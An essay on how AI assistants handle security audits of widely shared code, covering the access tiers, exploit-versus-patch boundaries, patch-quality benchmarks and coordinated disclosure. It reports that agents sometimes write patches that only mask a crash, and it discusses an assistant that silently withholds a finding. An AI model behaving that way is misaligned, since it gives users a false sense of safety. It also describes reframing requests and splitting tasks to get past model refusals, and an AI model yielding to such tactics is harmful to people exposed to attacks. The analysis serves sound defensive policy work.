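Some applicants are not approved for reasons unrelated to their work. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot override a failed verification. It also admits that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to reapply with no guarantee of success. One owner, writing in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* on OpenAI's forum, had held Blue for more than a month before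 being told that the account was ineligible or their identity could not be verified. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user reports that a work account could not use the required security setting and that a new personal account then failed verification. Two complaints can't establish how common such failures are, but they are reason enough for an assistant not to treat a lack of approval as a sign of bad intent.

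Small open-source projects face a different threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic offered maintainers six free months of its Max plan if their project had at least 5,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) or a million downloads from npm, a distribution service for JavaScript code. Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, reports that OpenAI named no exact figures for its comparable offer but asked about the same kinds of numbers. These are poor measures of how much damage a flaw could do, because a small decoding library with few stars may still reach millions of phones inside a popular product.

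The offers were subsidies, though, and a project that missed the threshold could still pay for a plan. OpenAI also invites maintainers who don't fit its criteria to apply and explain why their project matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* reports that open-source maintainers and nonprofits can register for Daybreak access, training and technical help. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers who use it get findings without qualifying for looser restrictions on a model.

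### After the approval

An approval describes a person or company at one moment, but the account may stay open for years. The most obvious danger is account theft, which is why OpenAI uses hardware keys. As Biometric Update explains, the ID check ties a real person to the account, and the key protects the account at each later login. An attacker who tricks the owner into revealing a password still can't copy the key's credential, because it never leaves the device. OpenAI may withdraw Blue from anyone who removes their last qualifying key or turns off the security setting, and anyone who loses access this way must verify their identity again.

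Sharing inside an organisation is harder to control. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25, and admits only people from the team named in the application. Defense Access has no default limit on users. On a Team plan it applies to every user and the administrator can't restrict it, so approving a company's security engineer also loosens the restrictions for its sales staff.

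A key doesn't protect against an approved user who turns to crime, so both companies also rely on monitoring and on their power to withdraw access. Anthropic's default rules require that humans be able to review automated safety flags, and at every tier the programme forbids extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. These measures work best when the misuse happens in the conversation, for example when a user asks for help attacking a named company.

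A dishonest user can get around these ownership checks when code is shared. The owner of a fork could obtain Defense Access, audit the image library, confirm an inherited flaw and patch the fork, all within the rules. If the owner then sold the details to someone who wanted to break into phones, the sale would happen elsewhere, and Anthropic would see only an ordinary audit in its records.

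## Findings, proofs of concept, exploits and patches

Checking who the user is cannot stop an approved person from selling a finding later, but the assistant still controls what it hands over. The developer in the example asked it to find the security holes in the image library and show that they are real. General advice would partly answer that request, and so would an image file that takes over the phone of anyone who opens it.

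### From general review to working exploit

An audit can describe or demonstrate a flaw in four ways, listed here from the least to the most directly useful for an attack.

1. A general review describes the state of the code without identifying a particular flaw. It might advise the developer to test the older parts of the library more, because they handle files from strangers. An attacker learns almost nothing from this.
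2. A finding gives the location and cause of one flaw, for example that a certain function trusts a size written in the image file. A maintainer needs this to fix the library. It spares an attacker the search, though the attacker must still work out how to reach the flaw and what to do with it.
3. A proof of concept for that flaw could be an image that crashes a test program. It shows a maintainer that the flaw is real and, later, whether the fix worked. It also shows an attacker that a file from outside can reach the flaw, and on a server that processes visitors' photographs the crash alone could do damage.
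4. A working exploit could be an image that runs an attacker's commands. Security teams use exploits to measure how serious a flaw is and to test whether their other defences would stop an attack. An attacker could use the same file against copies that nobody has updated.

A proof of concept for the image library may only cause a crash, and turning that crash into an exploit that controls a phone can take a lot of skilled work. With some other flaws, the proof of concept is already an exploit. If a photo website shows one customer's private album to another, for example, demonstrating the flaw means carrying out the attack.

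The order can also change with how hard the flaw was to find. In explaining the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic classes finding a flaw as low risk if other widely available models can find it, and otherwise puts it in the same high-risk category as developing exploits. This makes sense for shared code, since an unknown flaw in a library inside millions of phones may be more useful to an attacker than an exploit for an old flaw that most people have patched.

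### What a demonstration is for

An assistant that reported flaws but refused to demonstrate them would keep images that trigger a crash away from attackers who can't make their own, but maintainers would have to test each claim themselves. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that maintainers faced a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and that some had asked the company to send its own reports more slowly.

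Anthropic therefore has security firms reproduce many of its findings before it reports them. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2%, according to Anthropic's dashboard. That is a good rate, but the other 367 would have wasted maintainers' time. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. A user with less money and experience will probably send more false alarms, since checking ruled out most of the raw findings in Echo's study.

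The developer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Without a crashing image, the company can't easily tell whether the flaw is real or whether its patch has removed it. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyze a contest between automated systems that find and repair flaws. Three of the seven finalists let their systems write patches without an input that triggered the flaw, but all three considered this risky enough to limit such patches or hold them back until late in the contest.

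It is less clear that a demonstration helps anyone write a better fix. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) had AI agents try to repair 112 known bugs in 84 open-source projects. For the 62 bugs in Go projects, giving agents a short program that triggered the bug raised the share of patches that stopped that program from working from 69.4% to 95.2%. But the share that passed the project developers' own tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%, a difference of four bugs. For 25 bugs in C and C++, giving agents a file that triggered the bug changed neither figure, perhaps because the bug descriptions already included a trace of the crash.

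A working exploit should add even less. The repair to the image library is to stop the function from relying on the size in the file, and that repair is the same whatever commands an attacker might run afterwards. This is an inference, since Le and colleagues did not test full exploits.

An exploit might still help to check a fix, because a patch that blocks one harmful file can let another through. But a larger set of crashing inputs can also catch some incomplete patches. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested patches against variants of the original crashing input as well as the original. Adding the variants lowered the best agent's success rate from 97.2% to 81.7%, and none of them had to take control of a machine.

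Exploits can also settle arguments about severity. Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit for the wolfSSL flaw, showing that an attacker could forge the certificates needed for a fake bank website. Maintainers with many reports and little time have good reason to want that kind of evidence. But if an image from an untrusted source can make a widely used library write to the wrong part of memory, the maintainers should fix the flaw whether or not anyone has an exploit.

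### Patches, tests and reports

Anthropic classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. That is right for the payroll program, where a patch removes a flaw and attacks nothing. When the code is shared, attackers can also learn from the patch where the flaw was, and often why it was there, because the patch has to change the code that caused the problem.

Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or from seeing a security patch, and it gives this as its reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits. Maintainers need reports and patches, so a company that wants to limit the damage has to refuse to generate the exploits instead. This reasoning is sound, but the block covers only Anthropic's own models, and an attacker can give a published patch to any other model.

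A flaw remains dangerous until users install the patch. The software industry's convention, as Anthropic describes it, is for researchers to publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update. In an open-source project, though, the patch's code is usually public from the day of its release, so those 45 days offer little protection against an attacker who can read code.

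Many reported flaws remain unpatched for months. According to Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security, Anthropic's dashboard showed on May 22, 2026 that the company had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them. By November 2 the dashboard showed 5,087 reports and 629 patches, raising the patched share from about 6% to 12%. Some of the unpatched reports were recent, some may be false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Still, finding flaws has far outpaced fixing them, and these figures don't measure how many users have installed the fixes.

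Some users will never install the patch. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators of critical infrastructure tend to run highly customised hardware and software, so they often struggle to test patches and may be unable to apply them. A hospital scanner that contains a vulnerable image library could remain exposed for years after the official fix is released, and anyone could study that fix to locate the flaw.

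A patch to the company's fork doesn't protect other copies of the code, and if the fork is public, the patch can reveal the flaw to attackers before the upstream maintainers know about it. The assistant would write the same patch whether the fork is public or private, and it may have no way to tell which it is.

None of this is a good reason to withhold the patch. The flaw exists whether or not the AI writes a patch, and refusing would leave the developer's own users exposed too. Anthropic cites a long-held view in the security community that responsible publication helps defenders more than attackers. That view is most convincing for software that updates quickly, such as a web browser, and least convincing for the hospital scanner. Much of the remaining risk depends on when and where the developer publishes the patch.

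A regression test, which automatically checks that an old flaw hasn't returned, can reveal more than the patch does. The simplest one for the image library would open the crashing image and confirm that the program doesn't crash, so publishing the test would also publish the proof of concept. A maintainer can avoid this by adding the test some time after the patch.

The draft report to the maintainers covers where the flaw is, what causes it and how to reproduce it, so it contains the finding and often the proof of concept. If the developer owns only a fork, the report may be the most valuable result of the audit for everyone else, because it can lead to a fix in the official library. The report would also help attackers if it were posted on a public bug tracker, so an assistant that drafts one has reason to mention where to send it.

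### How often AI-written patches are right

A bad patch for shared code can be worse than no patch, because it leads users to think they are safe and shows attackers roughly where to find a flaw that still exists.

The largest contest so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In its final, in August 2025, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. The 43 patched flaws are 80% of the 54 found and 68% of the 63 planted, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

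Those totals combine the successes of seven systems. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the share of a team's patches that were correct ranged from 23.3% to 100%. The team with 100% had filtered its patches strictly, and the winner, Team Atlanta, had 83.8%. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25 flaws, of which the teams patched 12.

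Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler agents on the planted flaws, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Automatic checks first tested whether the program still built, the known input no longer triggered the flaw, and the project's tests succeeded. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the other agent. One faulty patch, for the image library libavif, stopped the crash but got colours wrong at the edges.

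Newer models write better patches, but those patches still stop a crash more often than they fix its cause. On the 112 bugs that Le and colleagues collected, patches from Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the proof of concept in 90.2% of cases and passed the developers' tests in 60.7%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.0, the figures were 77.7% and 43.8%.

A patch that fails a developer's test can still close the flaw. Le and colleagues describe a crash in a PHP function that produces a list of numbers. One possible patch prevents the crash but also rejects some inputs that PHP is supposed to accept. An attacker gains nothing from that patch, but it would break programs that rely on those inputs, so the maintainers would have good reason to turn it down.

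Shen and colleagues designed PatchBench to be harder than an earlier benchmark of public flaws. On the earlier benchmark, they found that about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models had memorised some of them. For PatchBench, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the software, rewrote the surrounding code, and kept only flaws whose proper fix lies away from where the program crashes. An agent solved a task if its patch stopped the original crash and its variants without changing the program's normal behaviour.

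Across 11 agents and 213 tasks, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the crashes and solved 59.2% of the tasks. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its solve rate to only 61.5%.

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller tests. In 41 of them, it added a check near the crash without removing the cause. Another agent stopped an overflow by deleting the feature that contained it. Even among the Codex patches that passed the fuller tests, the researchers judged by manual review that 7.1% left part of the cause in place.

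These rates would be too pessimistic for an ordinary flaw whose cause is close to the crash, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. For the image library, the pattern matters more than the exact percentage. An incomplete patch may protect the developer against the one image the assistant produced but not against a slightly different image from somebody else.

Agents do worse in *SecProbe* (2026), which asks them to identify flaws as well as repair them. No combination of model and tools fully passed more than 30% of its 353 tasks, but many attempts partly succeeded, with average scores between 51 and 76 out of 100.

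Maintainers accept AI-written security changes more often than these results might suggest. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) looked at security-related changes that AI agents proposed to GitHub projects. The projects accepted 49.6% of Copilot's changes and 86.6% of Codex's, with the other agents in between. But acceptance is weak evidence that a patch is correct, because a busy maintainer can easily approve one that only hides the symptom.

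### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat patches as routine work and exploits as work for approved organisations. The table shows the access each company lists for the main kinds of output.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | Ordinary access | Ordinary access |
| Assessing a vulnerability | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Developing an exploit | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access |
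| Writing a patch | Ordinary access | Ordinary access, for known issues |
| Checking a patch | Daybreak Blue | Not listed separately |

Ordinary access is more restricted in practice than the table suggests. As a safety margin, Anthropic blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests to Fable 5, including some searches for flaws that other models could find.

The crashing image is the hardest output to classify. OpenAI lists "proof-of-concept exploit development" under Red, and that phrase could cover both a harmless crash and a full attack. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that Blue doesn't support determining whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited. Yet OpenAI includes vulnerability triage in Blue, and it is hard to triage a flaw without asking whether it can be exploited. A developer with Blue access could reasonably expect the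 assistant to make the image and then find that it won't.

Anthropic's boundary suits maintainers better. Defense Access includes validating vulnerabilities, which most naturally covers a test image that crashes the library. Exploit development needs the higher tier. A maintainer working alone can apply for Defense Access but not for Daybreak Red, so the distinction could determine whether they can get evidence that a flaw is real.

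OpenAI's treatment of patches fits the evidence less well. Agents can usually write a patch that stops a known crash, but it is harder to find out whether the patch does anything more. OpenAI offers patch writing to everyone but lists patch validation under Blue. Some caution is reasonable, because checking a patch thoroughly can involve trying to attack it. But a volunteer maintainer without Blue may then get a faulty patch without the help needed to discover the fault.

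## Whether to judge the request by intent, content or uplift

OpenAI's and Anthropic's access tiers determine what an account may do in general, but the assistant still has to decide how to answer a particular message. The developer with the image library has given it one sentence of explanation and a folder of files. It could judge the request by what the developer claims to want, by what the request technically involves, or by uplift, meaning what an answer would let the developer do that other available tools don't already allow. It could also consider what would happen if it gave the same answer to everyone who might send that message. These approaches nearly always lead to the same answer for the payroll program, but they often lead to different answers for a library installed on other people's phones.

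### What the developer claims to want

The case for judging a request by its stated intent is that an audit's good or harm depends on how the person uses the results, and that most people tell the truth about their plans. Both premises are plausible. The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research also depends on purpose. Knowing the reason for a request also helps an assistant give a useful answer, even when the request raises no suspicion. A maintainer preparing a release needs a patch for the official library, while a fork owner may need a patch and a report to send upstream.

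OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, treats human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the October revision, which added a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

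An assistant that followed this passage wouldn't invent a secret criminal purpose for the developer, but the passage is about paternalism. One of its examples is a user who may regret sending an angry email, and the advice is to help that user reflect and then leave the decision to them. That user knows their own aims and bears most of the consequences, whereas the developer with the image library might be lying, and strangers would bear the consequences. The advice is useful for serving an honest developer well, but not for working out whether the developer is honest.

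Stated intent is an unreliable basis for judging a request because people can easily disguise a harmful one by claiming to test their own system, as the AI security company Irregular points out in its essay *Navigating Dual-Use*. For *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to search a cloud account, collect files that probably contained passwords, and then erase the logs. All three refused when the request had an openly malicious introduction and complied when it had a different one, though the actions were identical.

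An assistant should still give stated intent some weight. Although an attacker has every reason to claim a good purpose, hardly anyone honest would claim a bad one, so if the developer wrote that they wanted to break into phones, the assistant should believe it.

### What the request asks for

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, propose judging the technical substance of a request instead. Their premise is that an answer has the same uses whatever story comes with it. Security and AI safety experts wrote sample requests and labelled them while deliberately ignoring the stated intent. They then looked for pairs that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the labels until they found no more obvious counterexamples. They arrived at five dimensions:

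- Offensive Action Contribution is the share of the work in an attack that the model would do by complying.
- Offensive Risk is the harm to expect if the person asking is hostile. It combines the likelihood and severity of the harm, including how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
- Technical Complexity is the level of expertise in the answer, from a layperson's to that of someone with more than ten years in security.
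- Defensive Benefit is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation.
- Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users is how often honest people make such a request in their ordinary work.

Four versions of a request to scan a private code base show how the labels work. The experts rated each version on how much it would contribute to an attack.

| What the user asks for | Contribution to an attack |
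|---|---|
| Find syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none |
| Find common types of web vulnerability | Minimal |
| Find them and write exploits | Meaningful |
| Find them, write exploits, look for targets online and attack them | Full or nearly full |

On this scale, finding the flaws in the image library is a minimal contribution. The developer also wants the assistant to "show that they are real". An image that crashes the library might add little, but an exploit would make the contribution meaningful. An assistant that judged by content would need to find out which one the developer meant, whereas one that trusted the developer could supply either.

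The other dimensions matter because two requests can involve the same technique and still carry different risks. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making software start automatically, one on Windows computers and one on a Cisco network device. Both fall in the same class under three established models of cyberattacks, but the experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among honest users. This suggests that the other dimensions could help in judging requests about shared code, since the same kind of flaw matters more in the image library than in the payroll program.

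An AI company still has to choose which combinations of labels to allow, and the paper offers three example policies without recommending any of them. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under that policy, an AI would refuse to review the settings that direct traffic to an organisation's website and email, because the experts rated that request as medium risk. According to the paper, this policy would block many legitimate requests.

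As written, the definitions make audits of shared code look worse than they are. Defensive Benefit covers the user and the user's organisation, while Offensive Risk includes harm that spreads across supply chains. If the official maintainer of a phone library asks for an audit, a strict reading would count the possible harm to every phone with the library but only the benefit to the maintainer's own project, leaving out the phones' owners, who get the fix in an update. It would be easy to widen the definition of Defensive Benefit to include them.

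All four requests in the table also describe the code as private. The experts meant to set aside claims by the user, but this is one, and a match with a public library would contradict it.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge a larger problem with their labels, which apply to one request at a time. An attacker can divide harmful work into small requests that each look harmless. Their example is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign conducted with AI that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Each request in such a campaign may contribute little, but together the requests may supply decisive parts of an attack. Linder and colleagues therefore call their framework necessary but not sufficient and recommend controls that look across requests.

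Such controls are hard to apply to audits. Programmers normally work through a large library one file or function at a time, so the honest developer's requests would also arrive in small pieces. Adding them up would show that someone had audited the whole library, which is what the developer said they were doing.

The framework also depends on expert judgment that an AI company would have to automate. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task needed, and their estimates of how often honest users make a request were, according to the paper, highly subjective. These are reasons to be cautious about the labels, but not to trust the user's story instead, because the story is easier to manipulate.

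### How much the answer adds

The case for judging a request by uplift is that an assistant is responsible for the difference it makes. Answering a request that looks dangerous can still give an attacker nothing new. If a free tool already finds a flaw in an image library used on phones, for example, refusing to find it protects few phones.

Anthropic used this idea when it described the safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5 after making the model available again in 2026. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

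1. Prohibited use gives attackers far more than it gives defenders, or could do a great deal of harm. It includes ransomware, malware development and the sabotage of power or water systems.
2. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, bug bounty work, exploit development and "high-uplift vulnerability finding". Anthropic defines the last as finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find.
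3. Low-risk dual use tends to help defenders more than attackers. It includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
4. Benign use includes secure coding, debugging, and fixing simple or already identified flaws.

Anthropic aims to block the prohibited and high-risk categories, and expects to allow many low-risk requests that fall outside its safety margin. It acknowledges that security professionals routinely do high-risk work, and that whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and under what authorization. When it published the categories, it intended to keep blocking this work until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. So the uplift test limits what bad users can gain when Anthropic can't tell them from good ones.

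For shared code, the test has the uncomfortable result of restricting the most valuable findings most. If several popular models can find a flaw in the image library, somebody will probably report it soon, as the duplicate reports to the Linux kernel suggest, so the assistant's help saves the maintainers only a little time. But a flaw that only one model can find may remain in every phone that uses the library until that model finds it. Under Anthropic's categories, the assistant may look for the first kind of flaw but must not look for the second.

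The usual defense of leaving a flaw alone is that if nobody else can find it, attackers can't either, so leaving it does less harm in the meantime. That is reasonable for a few months, but it becomes less convincing as other models catch up, and by then the flaw may be in more products. The defense also depends on an AI company having a safer channel, such as Anthropic's OSS Scanner for maintainers, where it can examine the hard cases while ordinary users wait. Without one, users are protected only while attackers remain unable to find the flaw.

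The assistant also has to decide whether to search the library before it knows which flaws are there and which category they belong in. And "other widely available models" may not all find the same flaws. In Echo's comparison, most of the potential issues turned up in only one model's results, and a strict reading would put many of these in the high-risk category. Another run or a better prompt might have produced more overlap, so Echo's figures can't show how many of these issues the other models were unable to find. They do suggest that "no other model found it" is a poor guide to how hard a flaw is to find.

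Uplift also changes over time. In a draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which many Java programs use to keep logs. A model that found it in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have given attackers a large advantage, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. Because the scale measures only what the model adds to the danger, its rating of the same output falls from dangerous to harmless as other tools improve, even if some old copies of Log4j remain in use.

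The draft scale gives more weight to shared code than the four categories do. Under the scale, Anthropic may raise a severity rating because of a "difficult-to-discover critical vulnerability in widely deployed software". The categories give special treatment to industrial, telecom and financial systems but otherwise sort flaws by difficulty. A flaw that only Fable could find falls into the same category whether in the image library or the payroll program, even though the payroll flaw threatens one company and its owner is the person asking.

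### Everyone who might send the message

An assistant answers millions of people and can't see who is typing. Whatever it does for the developer, it will in effect also do for anyone else who sends the same words and files. So it could consider which answer would work out best across everyone who might send them, including the maintainer, the fork owner, the bug hunter and the person who wants to break into phones.

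Linder and colleagues apply half of this reasoning. They add up defensive value across all users but judge harm by the effect of a single answer. They argue that many people benefit a little from security help, while a few capable attackers cause most of the damage. That is a sensible reason to pay attention to the worst case, but it makes it hard to compare the total benefit with the harm from one answer.

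A small calculation with invented numbers can compare them. Suppose 1,000 people send the developer's message with the image library attached, of whom 980 are honest and 20 plan an attack. Giving them a patch, which also reveals the flaw, gives each honest sender 10 units of benefit and lets each attacker do 50 units of harm. Adding a working exploit gives each honest sender only 1 more unit of benefit, since the repair is the same without it, but lets each attacker do another 500 units of harm.

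| Output | Benefit from 980 honest senders | Harm from 20 attackers | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 9,800 | 1,000 | +8,800 |
| Exploit in addition | 980 | 10,000 | −9,020 |

Both rows describe the same group of requesters, 98% of whom are honest. Giving them the patch does much more good than harm, while giving them the exploit does the reverse. The fact that most requesters are honest is therefore a good reason to provide the patch, but not the exploit.

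More generally, let *p* be the share of attackers, *b* the benefit to each honest sender and *h* the harm from each attacker. Helping does more good than harm when (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *h*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *b* / (*b* + *h*). With these numbers, the patch is worth giving unless more than about one sender in six is an attacker, while giving the exploit does more harm than good if even two senders in a thousand are attackers.

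Under the same formula, the availability of other models favours helping only if attackers find them easier to use than honest people do. Suppose everyone could get nine tenths of the exploit's value from another model. The assistant's added harm would fall from 500 units to 50, but its added benefit would also fall, from 1 unit to 0.1, so it should still refuse. Attackers may well find the alternatives easier to use, since a careful volunteer may stop when an assistant refuses, while a determined attacker tries the next model. But the existence of other tools doesn't prove that the two groups behave differently.

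The main weakness of this approach is that nobody has good figures to put into the formula for the image library. An average could also mislead, because one of the 20 attackers might cause more damage than the other 19 combined. The group can grow too, because if attackers learn that a certain message gets an exploit, more of them will send it. And the approach can be unfair to individuals, since a maintainer with an excellent reason for wanting an exploit wouldn't get one because of what 20 strangers might do. The assistant can reduce this unfairness by using better evidence to place the maintainer in a smaller and more trustworthy group.

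Some guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec fits this approach. According to Newsroom America, minimising harm in the new version means respecting firm boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. An older version (OpenAI, 2025) already aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others", and those others include the owners of phones with the image library. A firm boundary also works as a policy for the whole group, because it applies regardless of how good one user's explanation is.

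Much of the developer's request falls inside those boundaries, where a model has to use its judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a way to help models do that in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz is doubtful, complaining that many of the new examples have several reasons pointing to the same answer and so teach little about difficult cases. An audit of shared code is difficult because the honest user's needs conflict with the safety of people outside the conversation. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent document, which emphasises character and virtue. Like rules, good character wouldn't reveal who the user is, but it might make an assistant more inclined to think about the phones' owners.

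### The image library under each approach

An AI could produce several outputs in response to the developer's request, and the approaches differ on some of them. The table assumes that the developer uses an ordinary account and has provided no evidence beyond the message and the files. The content column applies Linder and colleagues' labels to an example they didn't consider.

| Output | Stated intent | Content | Uplift | Everyone who might ask |
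|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw other models can find | Give | Give, except under a strict policy | Give | Give |
| A flaw only this model can find | Give | Depends on the company's threshold | Withhold | Depends on who can fix it |
| A patch for an identified flaw | Give | Give | Give | Give |
| A working exploit | Probably give | Probably withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

Every approach supports writing a patch for a flaw that the developer has already identified. Three of the approaches lean against writing an exploit, and stated intent supports it only because the developer's request to "show that they are real" could be read as asking for one. The choice of approach matters most when the flaw is hard to find.

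Linder and colleagues note that expert help increases what both unskilled attackers and unskilled defenders can do, so a request's technical complexity doesn't determine whether the AI should help. The calculation doesn't determine this either unless we know more about the senders. If many of them maintain the official library, finding the flaw could protect every phone, and *b* becomes very large. If most own forks and will fix only their own copies, *b* stays small while the harm from each attacker remains high.

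Suppose the person submits the same library but admits to wanting to break into phones. The content labels stay the same, because the labelling method ignores stated intent. A system that used them alone and allowed the developer's scan would wrongly allow this one too. Hardly any honest person would send such a message, so *p* is close to one and the calculation avoids this mistake.

For this reason, looking at the whole group seems the best of the four approaches, as long as it uses what the others provide. The technical content helps an assistant estimate the benefits and harms, and uplift limits those estimates to what its own help would change. Stated intent can also change the likely share of attackers, usually only slightly, but greatly if the user admits to a bad purpose. These estimates will be rough, but the patch and the exploit differ so much that a rough estimate is enough to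 separate them.

### Responses between yes and no

An assistant has options between answering every request and refusing every request. Irregular lists five responses: allow the request, allow it and monitor, allow it after some verification, refuse it and monitor, or refuse it. Monitoring can be useful even after a refusal because a series of refused requests may reveal more than any one of them.

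Monitoring lets a company grant access provisionally and check how a person uses it before deciding whether to continue it. Irregular suggests considering how long someone has used the system and how their requests have developed. Both methods would miss a dishonest user who stops once the audit finds a vulnerability. Auditing many unrelated libraries isn't a reliable warning sign, since bug hunters do that for a living.

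Verification changes who is making the request. If an identity check reduced the attackers from 20 in 1,000 to one, the exploit in the invented calculation would produce 999 units of benefit and 500 of harm, so giving it would be worthwhile even though the exploit would be no less dangerous than before. With two attackers, the harm would exceed the benefit, so a company would need to be very confident in its checks before relying on them for software inside millions of phones.

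Partial help is the most useful response when the developer has no special access. Linder and colleagues suggest that an incomplete answer can reduce the risk while keeping some of the value. The assistant could give the developer most of what they need for the repair by finding the flaw and writing a patch, but decline to write an exploit. It could also explain how to test the patch without producing the image that causes the crash. Linder and colleagues also suggest distinguishing between helping a person do something and doing it for them. For example, an agent might write a patch for the developer to review but not change the library on its own.

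The age of a flaw can also affect the answer. Irregular suggests that a company might refuse to write exploits for flaws that have just become public but allow them for older flaws that most systems should have patched. This works well for browsers that update themselves, but an old flaw may still be open in the image library of a hospital scanner, so a flaw's age is a poor guide to who has installed the fix.

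Sometimes the best response is a question. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec tells models to seek clarification when they need it or to offer safer alternatives. The assistant could ask whether the developer can change the official library and whether a crash would be enough to show that a flaw is real. Users could lie in their answers, but these questions would often help an honest user realize that they don't need an exploit.

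Partial help can go wrong if the user mistakes it for a complete audit. Suppose the assistant notices a serious flaw in the image library, decides that it is too dangerous to describe, and returns only a list of minor problems. The developer may conclude that the library is safe and ship it. The Spec's honesty principle, as Newsroom America summarises it, requires a model to be truthful about what it knows and does, so the assistant should at least say that it has left something out. An attacker would learn from this that there is something worth looking for, but would learn much less than from the finding itself. An honest developer would have a reason to get a full audit elsewhere.

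## Coordinated disclosure of flaws found with AI

Suppose the developer gets a full audit, and it finds a serious flaw in code that every copy of the image library shares. The library's maintainers need to know about the flaw before anyone downstream can get a fix, but announcing it publicly would also alert attackers. Researchers therefore normally use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainers privately and publish the flaw only after a fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed.

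### From private report to publication

The standard description of the process is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between researchers and software makers since 1988. For the image library, the steps would look roughly like this:

1. **Private report.** The developer contacts the maintainers through a channel that outsiders can't read, such as a security email address or GitHub's private reporting form. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, asks reporters for the shortest script that triggers the problem, the exact version, and above all the impact, meaning what an attacker controls and what they get out of it.
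2. **Confirmation.** The maintainers reproduce the problem and decide whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises them to acknowledge a report within a few days, even before they have assessed it, and never to run a stranger's proof of concept on their own machine.
3. **Fix.** They write the patch in a private copy of the project, because a public change would show attackers where to look. They may also give the patch early to companies that ship the library, under an embargo, which is a promise to stay silent until a set date.
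4. **Advisory.** On that date they release the new version with a notice that names the affected versions and explains how to update. The notice usually carries an identifier from the CVE catalogue. PHP's team issues its own, but Daubois reports that projects relying on GitHub for theirs can wait weeks.
5. **Publication.** Later, the finder or the maintainers publish the full technical details, so that other programmers can avoid the mistake and defenders can check whether anyone used it against them.

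If nobody answers the first message, the developer can turn to an outside coordinator such as the CERT center, which tries other contacts and can set a publication date itself. CERT's practice is to publish 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. A coordinator can also help when the maintainers do answer, because it can warn many affected companies at once, which the developer would struggle to do alone.

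### The dispute over deadlines

In the 1990s many researchers published flaws in full as soon as they found them, because companies had ignored their private reports. The companies objected that this helped criminals exploit the flaws before anyone could update. Disclosure deadlines are a compromise between the two positions, and both sides still complain about them.

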